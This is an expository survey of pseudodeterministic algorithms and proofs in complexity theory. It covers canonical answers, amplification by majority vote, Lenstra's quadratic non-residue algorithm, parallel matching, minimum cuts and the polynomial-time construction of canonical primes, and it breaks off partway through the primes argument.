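# Pseudodeterministic algorithms and proofs: computing and proving one canonical answer

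## What is a canonical answer, and why would anyone insist on one?

Pseudodeterminism is a concept from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a computation needs. A pseudodeterministic algorithm makes random choices, but it returns the same correct answer on nearly every run with the same input. This matters only for problems with several correct answers, where a randomized algorithm would ordinarily return different ones on different runs. In a pseudodeterministic proof, a powerful and possibly dishonest party can convince a weak one of a single fixed answer, but has only a small probability of convincing it of any other.

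### A problem with several correct answers

In complexity theory, a search problem is a task that may have several correct answers. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) defines it as a relation R, a set of pairs (x, y) where x is an input and y is a correct answer for x. An algorithm solves the problem if it finds a correct y, no matter which, for every x that has one.

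Santhanam's lecture slides *Pseudodeterminism for Queries and Communication* give a small example called Find1. The input is a string of n bits, at least half of which are 1s, and the task is to name a position that holds a 1. For the string 01101011, positions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 are all correct. A deterministic algorithm can read from the left until it meets a 1, but if the first half of the string is all 0s, it reads n/2 bits without finding one. Reading in a different order does not help in the worst case, because an adversary can put the 0s wherever the algorithm looks first. A randomized algorithm can check ten positions chosen at random. Since at least half of all positions hold a 1, all ten miss with probability at most 1 in 1,024, however long the string is. On a string of a million bits, the randomized algorithm reads ten bits, while a deterministic one may have to read about half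 a million.

But two people who run the random version on the same string will usually get different positions. Reporting the smallest of the ten positions that held a 1 doesn't help much, since the smallest of a few random positions is still random.

### The definition

A pseudodeterministic algorithm keeps the coins and gives up the variety. The standard definition, in the form that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (2012), in *On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms*, give it, says that a randomized algorithm A is pseudodeterministic for a search problem R if there is a function s with two properties:

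- for every input x that has a correct answer, s(x) is one of the correct answers (for other inputs s(x) is the empty string, which stands for "no answer");
- for every input x, Pr[A(x) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.

The value s(x) is the canonical answer for x. The probability is over A's coin tosses alone, so the guarantee holds for every input. A pseudodeterministic algorithm must return s(x) itself with probability at least 2/3, whereas an ordinary randomized algorithm only has to satisfy Pr[A(x) is correct] ≥ 2/3 and can split that probability among several correct answers.

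The definition requires only that some function s exist. This function may follow a rule that anyone can state in advance. The most common rule picks the lexicographically first answer (the first in dictionary order), which in Find1 is the leftmost 1. But s may also be determined only by the inner workings of A. The distinction matters a good deal to a user who distrusts the person who wrote A, but not to one who just wants the same result twice.

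### Why a majority vote works here and fails elsewhere

A probability of 2/3 is a weak guarantee on its own, since it ensures only a 4/9 chance that two independent runs both return the canonical answer. To strengthen it, we can run A t times with fresh coins and output the answer that more than half of the runs returned. This vote can fail only if at most half of the runs return s(x), whereas we expect two thirds of them to.

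Three runs reduce the worst-case error only from 1/3 to 7/27, or about 26%, and eleven reduce it to about 12%. The error then falls exponentially. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, shows that the error after t runs is at most e^(−t/18). So 249 runs suffice for an error below one in a million, and 375 for one in a billion. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable error, and Goldreich and colleagues point out that this factor multiplies the amount of every resource the algorithm uses.

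The figure 2/3 is a convention. An algorithm that returned the canonical answer with probability 0.51 would also work in principle, although by the same bound it would need about 69,000 runs to reduce the error to one in a million. Santhanam states more generally that an efficient pseudodeterministic algorithm with error below 0.49 exists exactly when one with error below 2^(−n) does. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that once the error is that small, no polynomial-time observer who sees only inputs and outputs can tell the algorithm from a deterministic one.

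None of this holds for an arbitrary randomized algorithm. Suppose a string has a million bits, exactly half of them 1s, and each run of the Find1 sampler returns a random position that holds a 1. After 249 runs, the chance is about 94% that all the answers differ, so that each has one vote. Correctness doesn't depend on the vote here, because anyone can check an answer by reading a single bit. Agreement does depend on it, and no number of repetitions will make the sampler favor one answer.

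The failure is less obvious when there are only two possible answers. *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (Göös, Harms and colleagues, 2026) opens with a problem called Gap Majority, in which the output must be 1 if at least two thirds of the input bits are 1s, must be 0 if at most one third are, and can be either in between. Outputting one randomly chosen bit solves the problem with probability at least 2/3 on every input where the answer matters. On a string with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, however, the output is a fair coin toss. The majority of 249 such outputs is also a fair coin toss, so the vote always has a winner, but the winner can change from run to run.

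### Unique by nature, or singled out

Some problems have just one correct answer. A whole number has one factorization into primes, and a yes-or-no question has one right answer, provided that answer is settled for every input. Any randomized algorithm that is usually right on such a problem is automatically pseudodeterministic, so Goldreich and colleagues regard these problems as poor examples of the notion. Santhanam describes pseudodeterminism as "a property of the algorithm rather than of the problem", and the interesting cases are those where many answers are correct and the algorithm singles one out.

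Having only one answer is easy to confuse with choosing one answer from many, partly because early papers used the word "unique" for both. In satisfiability, the input is a logical formula over variables that can be true or false, and an answer is an assignment of values that makes the formula true. The formula "a or b" has three such assignments, and a formula with n variables can have up to 2^n. In a well-known result from the 1980s, Valiant and Vazirani asked whether satisfiability is hard because formulas can have so many solutions. They found that it stays hard (in a sense that allows randomized translations between problems) even for formulas that have at most one. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their question is different. They allow formulas with exponentially many solutions and ask whether someone can choose one solution per formula so that a weak party can verify the choice.

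Wherever a correct answer exists, "the first in dictionary order" names a canonical one, but computing it may be hard. Santhanam gives an extreme case. The problem is to find, for a given n, an n-bit string that no computer program shorter than n − 3 bits can print. At least seven eighths of all n-bit strings qualify, because there are too few programs that short to print more than an eighth of them. An algorithm that outputs n random bits therefore errs at most one time in eight. If a pseudodeterministic algorithm A solved the problem, one could write a program that contains A and n, tries every possible sequence of coin tosses, and prints the string that A returns more than half of the time. The text of A has a fixed length, and n takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, this program would be far shorter than n − 3 bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can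 print, so A cannot exist.

The problem is unusual in that no algorithm can check whether a proposed string is correct, and the argument depends on this. Impossibility results are much harder to prove when answers can be checked.

### Provers, verifiers and a few complexity classes

A party that cannot find the canonical answer alone may get it, along with a proof, from a stronger party. The stronger party is called the prover, and it is not trusted. The weaker one, the verifier, can toss coins but must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is below some fixed power of the input's length. In an interactive proof, the two exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects (a rejection is usually written ⊥). An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with small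 probability. In a pseudodeterministic proof, the verifier must also reject, with high probability, any correct answer that is not the canonical one.

Theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by what it takes to settle them. The following classes recur in the literature on canonical answers:

- P: a deterministic algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time.
- BPP: a randomized algorithm does so, with probability at least 2/3 of being right on every input.
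- NP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof of it that a verifier can check in polynomial time without coins. Whether a formula is satisfiable is such a question, and a satisfying assignment is the proof.
- coNP: the same holds whenever the answer is no. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs here, because a satisfying assignment refutes it.
- MA: the prover sends one message, as in NP, and the verifier may toss coins when checking it.
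- AM: the verifier first sends the prover some random bits, and the prover replies. Any interactive proof with a constant number of messages can take this form, so AM stands for constant-round proofs in general.

The letters M and A stand for Merlin, the powerful prover, and Arthur, the verifier.

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP. An NP question has the form "is there a y such that some easily checked condition holds?" One level up, the form is "is there a y such that, for every z, the condition holds?", and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Asking for the first satisfying assignment of a formula in dictionary order introduces such an alternation, because y is first if it satisfies the formula and every earlier assignment fails to. Most complexity theorists believe that each level contains questions that the one below does not. If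 some level added nothing to the one below, the hierarchy would collapse to that lower level. Nobody has proved that the hierarchy does not collapse, so a theorem of the form "if X, then the hierarchy collapses" is strong evidence against X but does not refute it.

### Where the notion came from

In the 1990s, before the term "pseudodeterministic" existed, theorists studied single-valued nondeterminism, in which an algorithm may guess, but all guesses that lead to any output must lead to the same one. The setting allowed no randomness and no error. *Computing Solutions Uniquely Collapses the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Hemaspaandra, Naik and colleagues, 1996) shows that the hierarchy collapses if such an algorithm can pick one satisfying assignment out of a possibly exponential number.

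Gat and Goldwasser (2011) applied the idea to randomized algorithms in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*. They called their algorithms Bellagio algorithms, presumably after the casino, following the older terms Monte Carlo and Las Vegas. They gave several examples for problems with no known deterministic polynomial-time algorithm, the only situation in which the idea is useful. By 2012, Goldreich and colleagues were using the term "pseudodeterministic", which became the standard name.

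Huynh and Nordström (2012), in *On the Virtue of Succinct Proofs*, arrived at the same idea independently, for a different purpose. They wanted to show that certain systems of logical proof cannot keep proofs short while also using little memory. Their method turned a proof that did both into a conversation between two players looking for a violated clause of a formula. They then showed that this conversation must be long if the players have to find the same clause regardless of their coin flips. They called such protocols consistent, and used the canonical answer only as a tool for proving hardness.

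The definition has been easy to adapt to other settings. Goldwasser and colleagues extended it to interactive proofs in 2017, and *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) applies it almost word for word to quantum computers, whose outputs are inherently random.

### Who chooses the parameters?

The main reason to want a canonical answer is reproducibility: two parties who run the same algorithm separately, with no shared source of coins, will almost always get the same result. Gat and Goldwasser also wanted to use canonical answers to check computations delegated to other machines. If two machines should both return the canonical answer s(x), a disagreement is a sign that one of them has failed or cheated, apart from the small chance of an unlucky run. The client learns nothing from a disagreement when honest machines can return different correct answers.

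Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2019), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, give another application, which concerns trust. Many cryptographic systems rely on public parameters that all users share, such as a prime p and a generator g, a number whose successive powers run through all the nonzero remainders modulo p. Many pairs (g, p) are valid, and a central authority typically picks one and announces it. They ask how anyone can know that the authority did not deliberately choose a pair for which it has a trapdoor, secret information that lets it break everyone else's encryption.

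Checking the pair does not answer the question, because a prime with a trapdoor also passes every test of validity. Suppose, for illustration, that one valid pair in a million has a weakness that the authority knows how to exploit. An honest random choice would produce such a pair once in a million times, but a dishonest authority can pick one every time and claim that it chose at random, which no user can disprove. The same problem arises with any supplier whose answers others can check but not reproduce, including an untrusted AI system.

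If the authority had to prove that the announced pair is the canonical one, it could no longer choose the pair. It would have to publish s(x) or fail to convince anyone, whatever its private coins were. Goemans and colleagues give this as a motive for their work, though the proofs they construct are for other problems, including linear programming. The argument also requires the rule behind s to be public and fixed before the authority can influence it, which the definition alone does not guarantee. Otherwise, the authority could look for a rule that yields the pair it wants. The canonical pair might still be weak, but that would be bad luck rather than the authority's doing.

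## How can an algorithm toss coins and still always return the same answer?

The usual method is to use coin tosses only to answer yes-or-no questions that each have one right answer, and to build the output from those answers. A randomized algorithm may answer such a question wrongly, but repeating it makes errors rare. Every run that gets all the answers right produces the same output.

### A point where a polynomial is not zero

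Suppose we have a polynomial f in n variables and want to find values of the variables that make f nonzero. This is harder than it sounds because f may be given as a compact formula that is easy to evaluate at a point but would take exponentially long to multiply out. For instance, the formula (x + y)² − x² − 2xy − y² is zero everywhere, and this can be much harder to see in longer formulas.

Random guessing is a good way to find a point where the polynomial f is nonzero. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if f has degree at most d and is not zero everywhere, and each variable gets a random value from a set T, then f is zero at the chosen point with probability at most d/|T|. With degree 10 and a T of 1,000 values, a random point succeeds at least 99% of the time. But with three variables there are a billion points to draw from, so two runs will almost never return the same point.

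Gat and Goldwasser, who credit the observation to Amir Shpilka, use the lemma only to answer the question "Is this polynomial zero everywhere?" They fix the variables one at a time and try the values of T in order. Take f(x, y, z) = xy − xz, and let T begin 0, 1, 2:

1. Setting x = 0 leaves 0, which is zero everywhere, so the algorithm rejects 0.
2. Setting x = 1 leaves y − z, which is not, so it keeps x = 1.
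3. Setting y = 0 leaves −z, so it keeps y = 0.
4. Setting z = 0 gives the value 0, so it rejects 0.
5. Setting z = 1 gives −1, and the algorithm outputs (1, 0, 1).

The output is the lexicographically first point at which f is not zero. The algorithm tosses coins to choose the points at which it tests each leftover polynomial, and those points never enter the output.

The test errs in one direction only. It always recognizes a polynomial that is zero everywhere, but it can mistake a nonzero polynomial for zero if the polynomial happens to be zero at every sampled point. The algorithm then skips a good value, and it either ends at a later point or wrongly reports that f is zero everywhere. The risk of such an error depends on how many tests the algorithm runs. At most d values of a variable can turn a nonzero polynomial into the zero polynomial, so the algorithm never tries more than d + 1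 values per variable. With 100 variables and degree 10, that makes at most 1,100 tests. If T has 20 values, a single random point fails to reveal that a polynomial is nonzero with probability at most 1/2, and 40 points all fail with probability below one in a trillion. The whole run therefore departs from the canonical answer with probability at most about one in a billion.

### Square roots, starting from −1

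In other algorithms, the coin tosses affect an intermediate result, and a fixed rule then removes their influence. The earliest example that Gat and Goldwasser cite, from the number theorists Hendrik Lenstra and Bart de Smit, finds a quadratic non-residue modulo a prime p. In arithmetic modulo p, only the remainder after division by p counts. A number from 1 to p − 1 is a quadratic residue if it has a square root in this arithmetic, and a non-residue if it has none. Modulo 17, for example, the residues are 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16, and the non-residues are 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 and 14.

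A candidate a is easy to test, because a raised to the power (p − 1)/2 is 1 modulo p for a residue and −1 for a non-residue. Exactly half of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 are non-residues, so random guessing takes two tries on average. Trying 2, 3, 4 and so on in order would always return the smallest non-residue. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, this search needs at most about (log p)² tries. But the hypothesis is unproved, and the bounds proved without it grow as a power of p, which makes them too large to be useful for a prime with hundreds of digits.

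Lenstra's algorithm starts at −1, which is the same as p − 1. If the current number has no square root, the algorithm outputs it. Otherwise the number has two roots, b and p − b, and the algorithm moves to the smaller one. For p = 17 the run is as follows:

- 16 has the roots 4 and 13, so the algorithm moves to 4.
- 4 has the roots 2 and 15, so it moves to 2.
- 2 has the roots 6 and 11, so it moves to 6.
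- 6 has no root, so it outputs 6.

The algorithm tosses coins because the standard procedure for taking square roots modulo p needs a non-residue, which it finds by random guessing. The algorithm therefore finds an arbitrary non-residue first and uses it to compute the canonical one. The arbitrary non-residue determines which of the two square roots the procedure returns. For 16 modulo 17, the procedure returns 4 if it uses the non-residue 3, and 13 if it uses 6. The algorithm always keeps the smaller root, so its answer doesn't depend on the guess. Without that rule, the run could also go 16, 13, 8, 5, and different choices of roots could lead to any of the eight non-residues.

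The run is short because each square root doubles the number's order, which is the smallest positive power to which the number must be raised to get 1, and the order always divides p − 1. The number −1 has order 2, so for p = 17 the numbers 16, 4, 2 and 6 have orders 2, 4, 8 and 16. Write p − 1 as 2^k · Q with Q odd. After k − 1 roots the order is 2^k. A further root would have order 2^(k+1), which does not divide p − 1, so no such root exists. Since k is at most log₂ p, the algorithm takes fewer than log₂ p roots. For p = 17, k is 4 and there are three roots, which agrees with Gat and Goldwasser's proof. When p leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, −1 is a non-residue and the algorithm stops at once.

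The canonical answer here follows a rule that anyone can state in advance, although it is not the smallest non-residue, which for 17 would be 3. The output is never wrong, because the coins affect only how long the algorithm runs. Gat and Goldwasser deliberately allowed a different answer with very small probability, because their search for a nonzero point cannot rule one out.

Gat and Goldwasser use a similar idea to find generators, the numbers that cryptographic systems publish along with a prime. Their algorithm handles primes of the form p = kq + 1, where q is a prime and k is small. It finds a generator g at random and computes g^q, g^(2q), ..., g^(kq) modulo p. These are exactly the k numbers whose order divides k, so every generator yields the same set. For p = 29, with k = 4 and q = 7, the generator 2 yields 12, 28, 17, 1, and the generator 8 yields 17, 28, 12, 1. The algorithm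 picks the smallest member of order k, which is 12, and multiplies it by 16, a number of order q that it finds without tossing coins. The product modulo 29 is 18, the canonical generator. Because the algorithm lists all k numbers, it runs in polynomial time only if k is at most a fixed power of log p. They left the problem open for general primes.

### What the method can reach

Gat and Goldwasser also proved that every pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithm could, in principle, work by building its answer from decisions. Goldreich and colleagues state the theorem in terms of oracles, imaginary subroutines that answer every instance of some yes-or-no question correctly in one step. A search problem has a pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithm if and only if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve it with an oracle for some question in BPP. The theorem allows for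 inputs that have no answer. (A similar theorem, with questions that a prover helps to settle, holds for pseudodeterministic proofs.)

For one direction, suppose that a deterministic algorithm solves the problem with an oracle, making at most m queries. It produces one fixed answer s(x) for each input x. Now replace the oracle with a BPP algorithm, repeated until its error is below 1/(3m). The chance that any of the m replies is wrong is then below 1/3. If all the replies are right, the run is the same as with the oracle and outputs s(x). Later queries may depend on earlier replies, but right replies always lead to the same next query. If m is 1,000, then 375 runs per query keep the total error below one in a million.

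For the other direction, let A be a pseudodeterministic algorithm, and consider the question "Is the i-th bit of A's output on x equal to 1 with probability at least 2/3?" Since A returns s(x) with probability at least 2/3, that bit is 1 with probability at least 2/3 if the i-th bit of s(x) is 1, and at most 1/3 if it is 0. Running A once and reading the bit therefore answers the question with error at most 1/3, so the question is in BPP. A deterministic algorithm with an oracle for this question can query each bit in turn and output s(x).

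The questions in this second half can be quite artificial. For non-residues, one would ask about a single binary digit of the number at which Lenstra's algorithm stops, and the easiest way to find that digit is to run the algorithm.

Most complexity theorists expect that P = BPP, meaning that randomness does not help with yes-or-no questions in polynomial time. In that case a deterministic algorithm can answer the oracle's questions itself, so every problem with a pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithm also has a deterministic one. Goldreich and colleagues prove the converse. If some yes-or-no question is in BPP but not in P, one can turn it into a search problem with many correct answers. For an input of n bits, a correct answer is the right bit (1 for yes, 0 for no) written n times, followed by any n bits, so each input has 2^n correct answers. A pseudodeterministic algorithm can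 compute the right bit and fill the second half with 0s, but no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can always get the first half right.

So pseudodeterminism may not make any more problems solvable in polynomial time. It could still save much time, because the theorem guarantees only that the deterministic replacement runs in polynomial time, and the replacement might need n^10 steps where the original needs n². The savings are even larger in settings with tighter limits than polynomial time.

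Lenstra's algorithm never returns a noncanonical answer. Goldreich and colleagues treat such algorithms separately, as a stricter type that returns either s(x) or, with small probability, a failure signal. The same theorem holds for this type with ZPP in place of BPP. ZPP is the class of questions that randomized algorithms can answer in polynomial time without ever erring, if they may sometimes report failure.

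### Questions without a right answer

The method fails when the natural questions do not always have a right answer. One example is the class of search problems for which randomized algorithms can both find an answer and check one in polynomial time. This class includes finding a prime between n and 2n, which Gat and Goldwasser considered perhaps the most compelling challenge for their idea.

We can find a correct answer by fixing the randomized algorithm's coins one by one, but the answer may change from run to run. For each coin in turn, we estimate by sampling how often the algorithm succeeds after heads and after tails, and keep the better side. This leads to a correct answer if the estimates are accurate enough. But if the algorithm succeeds 70.1% of the time after heads and 70.0% after tails, a few thousand samples will favor heads in some runs and tails in others, and the two choices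 may lead to different answers. Taking more samples does not solve this in general, because the two rates can be arbitrarily close or equal.

A promise problem is a question that an algorithm must answer correctly only on some inputs. Goldreich had earlier shown that every search problem of the kind just described reduces to promise problems that randomized algorithms can solve. Goldreich and colleagues point out that this reduction does not yield a canonical answer, because the replies on inputs outside the promise may be arbitrary and can change the course of the search. They could not determine whether all these search problems have pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithms. If some do not, then some promise problems can be solved with coin tosses but not without them.

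They did find one problem such that, if it has a pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithm, so does every search problem of the kind. The input is a logical circuit that reads two strings, y and z, of equal length. A correct answer is a y for which the circuit accepts at least two thirds of all z. At least two thirds of all y are guaranteed to be correct, so guessing y at random solves the problem. To reduce another search problem to this one, let y be the coin tosses of the algorithm that finds an answer and z those of the algorithm that checks it. A canonical y then fixes the finder's coin tosses, so the finder always returns the same answer.

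### Perfect matchings in parallel

Even when every question has a right answer, asking them one after another may take too long. This happens in parallel computing, where many processors work at once and the goal is to finish in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of log n. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve this fast.

The standard example is bipartite perfect matching. Given n workers and n jobs, with an edge between each worker and every job they can do, the task is to give every worker a different job. Sequential algorithms solve this in polynomial time without tossing coins. According to *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026), the first progress on a parallel solution was an algebraic algorithm Lovász published in 1979. It uses an n × n matrix with a separate variable for each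 edge and a 0 wherever there is no edge. The determinant has one term for each perfect matching, and these terms cannot cancel. A perfect matching therefore exists exactly when the determinant is not the zero polynomial, which the algorithm tests by substituting random numbers for the variables.

This tells us whether there is a matching, but we also want to find one. Settling the workers one by one would give a canonical matching, but it takes n rounds. For a million workers that is a million rounds, while (log₂ n)² is only about 400. Checking all the edges at once to see whether each is in some perfect matching doesn't work either. If two workers can each do either of two jobs, there are two perfect matchings, and each of the four edges belongs to one of them. All four edges pass the check, so we still don't know which two to take.

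Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani solved this problem in 1987 with the isolation lemma. Their algorithm gives each edge a random whole-number weight from a range of polynomial size. With high probability, exactly one perfect matching has the smallest total weight, so each processor can check whether its own edge is in that matching, and the selected edges together form a perfect matching. But a new run draws new weights, and a different matching may have the smallest total weight.

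Goldwasser and Grossman (2017) therefore made the weights canonical. Their parallel algorithm uses coins to compute weights that are almost always the same and that single out one lightest matching (described in Agarwala and Varma, 2025, *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems*). It then passes the weighted graph to an ordinary randomized algorithm for finding the lightest matching. Since only one answer is correct, that algorithm's coins cannot change the result. Anari and Vazirani (2020) achieved the same for general graphs, in which an edge may join any two vertices. Both algorithms are slower than their randomized counterparts by a polynomial factor.

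For bipartite graphs, efficient parallel matching algorithms no longer need randomness. Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf, in *A Deterministic Parallel Algorithm for Bipartite Perfect Matching*, had already removed nearly all the randomness from the isolation lemma, but their method needed slightly more than polynomially many processors. In June 2026, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, announced a deterministic algorithm that needs only polynomially many. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was initially cautious, writing in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that the paper "credibly claims to show" the result and would, if correct, settle a problem open since the 1980s. A month later, Kopparty and Saraf published a simplified version of the test for whether a matching exists, with their own complete proof.

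Their test replaces the random numbers with fixed polynomials, which makes the matrix much larger. For 100 workers and 100 jobs, Lovász's matrix has 100 rows. Kopparty and Saraf's has about two million, and the matrices in the June 2026 paper are larger still. The pseudodeterministic algorithm of 2017 is no longer the only way to get the same bipartite matching every time in NC, with polynomially many processors, though removing the coins altogether may take more computation in practice. The June 2026 result does not extend to general graphs, as Oded Goldreich points out in his comments on *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, so it does not replace Anari and Vazirani's algorithm.

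### Minimum cuts

A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two non-empty groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between them. Many cuts can have the minimum weight. In a ring of five vertices whose edges all have weight 1, any two edges define a minimum cut, so there are ten minimum cuts.

Agarwala and Varma also adjust the weights until one answer is left, but their method adds only logarithmic factors to the running time. It works with any randomized algorithm for minimum cuts. It numbers the vertices and fixes one, say vertex 1. We call the group without vertex 1 the far side of the cut.

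The algorithm first narrows the minimum cuts to those with the smallest far side. It multiplies all the original weights by n + 1, then adds an edge of weight 1 from vertex 1 to every other vertex. Each added edge crosses the cut exactly when its other end is on the far side, so together they add the size of the far side to the cut's weight. This is always less than n + 1, so it can only break ties. In the ring, the four cuts with far sides {2}, {3}, {4} and {5} remain.

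Any cuts that are still tied have far sides that are equal in size and cannot overlap. If two of them shared a vertex, the cut with only the shared vertices on its far side would also be a minimum cut, by a standard property of cuts called submodularity. Its far side would be smaller, but the tied cuts were chosen because theirs were the smallest. The highest-numbered vertex on any of the tied far sides therefore belongs to just one of them, and that cut is the canonical answer. In the ring, this cut separates vertex 5 from the rest.

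To find it, the algorithm adds another tie-breaking weight of 1 for each far-side vertex numbered below some threshold x. If x is just high enough that all but one of the vertices on the tied far sides add this weight, one cut is lighter than all the others. A binary search finds such an x in about log₂ n steps, or about 20 for a million vertices. In the ring, it tries x = 3, 4 and 5.

At each step, the algorithm must check whether the minimum cut is unique, a question with one right answer. It finds one minimum cut, then runs the randomized algorithm twice more with weights that favor any other minimum cut. If another exists, at least one of these runs returns a different cut, unless the randomized algorithm errs.

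The table compares the result with the best randomized and deterministic algorithms that Agarwala and Varma cite, for a graph with n vertices and m edges. Õ hides powers of log n. A streaming algorithm reads the edges in order, in one or more passes, with limited memory. In the cut-query setting, an algorithm can learn about the graph only by naming a cut and receiving its weight.

| Setting | Randomized | Pseudodeterministic | Deterministic |
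|---|---|---|---|
| One processor, time | O(m log² n) | O(m log³ n log log n) | Õ(m) |
| Streaming with Õ(n) memory | O(log n) passes | O(log² n) passes | none known, even with n^1.99 memory and Õ(1) passes |
| Cut queries | Õ(n) | Õ(n) | O(n²/log n) |
| Parallel, total work | Õ(m) | Õ(m) | polynomial, apparently above n^10 |

On one processor, finding the canonical answer multiplies the running time by log n · log log n. The log n comes from the binary search, and the log log n from making each call reliable enough that all of them succeed together. For a million vertices, the factor is about 86, ignoring constants. The advantage over the deterministic algorithm, which Henzinger and colleagues published in 2024, is harder to judge. That algorithm also runs in nearly linear time, and Agarwala and Varma say only that its power of log n seems high and that it is far more complicated.

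The other settings show a clearer advantage. With cut queries, the best deterministic method they know of reconstructs the entire graph, which takes about n²/log n queries for n vertices. For a million vertices, that is about 50 billion queries, while the pseudodeterministic algorithm uses one million times some power of log n.

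## Can the same large prime be found on every run?

Gat and Goldwasser's challenge of finding a canonical prime has become the standard hard test for pseudodeterministic algorithms. The input is a length n, and any n-bit prime is a correct answer. In his comments on *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*, Oded Goldreich calls problems whose only input is a length the archetypical case.

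Testing random n-bit numbers until one is prime is efficient, because about one in 0.69n is prime and the deterministic primality test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found in the early 2000s runs in polynomial time. For n = 1000, the search takes about 693 tries on average, or half as many if it skips even numbers. But there are roughly 2^990 primes of that length, so two runs will almost certainly return different primes.

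The obvious canonical choice is the smallest prime of the given length. For n = 1000, we can start at 2^999 and test each number in turn. This is probably fast, but nobody can prove it, as the blog *Computational Complexity* (2023) notes. The best theorem on gaps between consecutive n-bit primes, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) cite in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*, allows gaps of about 2^(0.525n), or 2^525 for n = 1000. A cleverer deterministic method from 1987 needs about 2^(0.5n) steps, and Chen, Lu and colleagues know of no better unconditional bound. Polymath 4, an online collaboration of mathematicians, tried to improve it but could not do so without unproved assumptions. If Cramér's conjecture is true, the gaps are at most a constant times n², and the search would need about a million tests for n = 1000, up to that constant.

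People who need to agree on a 1000-bit prime can take the first one above 2^999, but theorists lack an algorithm that provably finds a canonical prime in polynomial time.

Building the answer from yes-or-no questions does not help here. We could ask whether there is a prime among the first 2^k numbers above 2^999, and narrow the range by changing k. Random sampling works if primes are common in the range, and testing every number works if the range is short. But no known theorem rules out that a range of 2^400 numbers contains only a few primes, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

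### Two cases, one of which must hold

Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time*, made the first major progress, using complexity theory instead of number theory. As Chen and colleagues retell it, the argument concerns a particular yes-or-no problem L, which is as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. There are two cases:

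- A randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve L. It can then solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory. Finding the smallest n-bit prime is such a problem, because a brute-force search can reuse the same memory for each candidate. A randomized algorithm can therefore find the smallest prime in polynomial time, for every n.
- No such algorithm can solve L. An earlier theorem by Trevisan and Vadhan then turns the hardness of L into a substitute for randomness. It gives a list of at most 2^(n^ε) strings that, for infinitely many n, looks random to every efficient test. The primality test is efficient and accepts about one random string in 0.69n, so it must accept some strings on the list. The first of these is the canonical prime.

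The constant ε can be any positive number. Ignoring constants, which may be large, the list for ε = 1/2 and n = 1000 would have about 3 billion strings, compared with the 2^500 steps of the deterministic method. Nobody knows which case holds, but Oliveira and Santhanam derived a single explicit algorithm that works in either case. It takes subexponential time and succeeds for infinitely many lengths, but not necessarily all.

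The second case is the slow one, and the argument cannot speed it up. The same reasoning does not apply to the computation that produces the list, because Trevisan and Vadhan's theorem works only for the specially constructed problem L.

### A theorem that works for any shallow computation

Chen and colleagues, a group of five that includes Oliveira and Santhanam, reached polynomial time in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Big Prime Number* (2023), the researchers combined the necessary ideas that spring at a workshop in Berkeley. Hanlin Ren had the initial ideas for combining Oliveira and Santhanam's approach with a recent theorem by Lijie Chen and Roei Tell.

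Chen and Tell's theorem turns almost any long computation into a list of candidate strings, as long as the computation is shallow, meaning that enough processors working at once could finish it in a few rounds. Brute-force search for a prime qualifies because the processors can test all the numbers at the same time.

Let f be a shallow computation that takes T steps, and let M be the length of the primes we want. The theorem gives a list of M-bit strings that an algorithm can compute in time polynomial in T. At least one of the following is then true:

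- The list contains a prime.
- A randomized algorithm can use the primality test for M-bit numbers to compute the output of f in time polynomial in M and the number of rounds. This may be far less than T.

Tell (2025), in his lecture notes *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, explains why a primality test could speed up an unrelated computation. The list contains one batch of strings for each round of f, built from a record of all the values in that round. Suppose that no string on the list is prime. The primality test then distinguishes each batch from random strings, because it rejects the whole batch but would accept some random strings. A procedure called reconstruction uses this difference to learn a small circuit that reproduces the round's record. To do so, it must look up individual values in the record. It calculates each one from two values in the previous round, for which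 it already has a small circuit. Working forward from the input, it reaches the output of f without carrying out the full computation. The actual proof also encodes each record as a polynomial, which makes the lookups harder.

Reconstruction is randomized, but it is designed to compute the output of f, which is fixed. If f searches for a prime in a fixed order, reconstruction returns the same prime on almost every run.

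### The chain of lengths

Chen and colleagues apply this theorem again and again, at longer and longer lengths:

1. Start with some length n₀, and let f₀ be the brute-force search for the smallest n₀-bit prime, which takes about 2^n₀ steps. Apply the theorem to f₀ with the target length n₁ = n₀^β, where β is a fixed constant.
2. If the resulting list contains no prime, reconstruction computes the output of f₀ in polynomial time. This is a canonical n₀-bit prime, so the algorithm has succeeded at length n₀.
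3. If the list does contain a prime, we can find an n₁-bit prime by searching the list. This takes about 2^n₀ steps, up to a power, instead of 2^n₁. Let f₁ be the computation that builds the list and returns the first prime on it.
4. Apply the theorem to f₁ with the target length n₂ = n₁^β, and continue in the same way.

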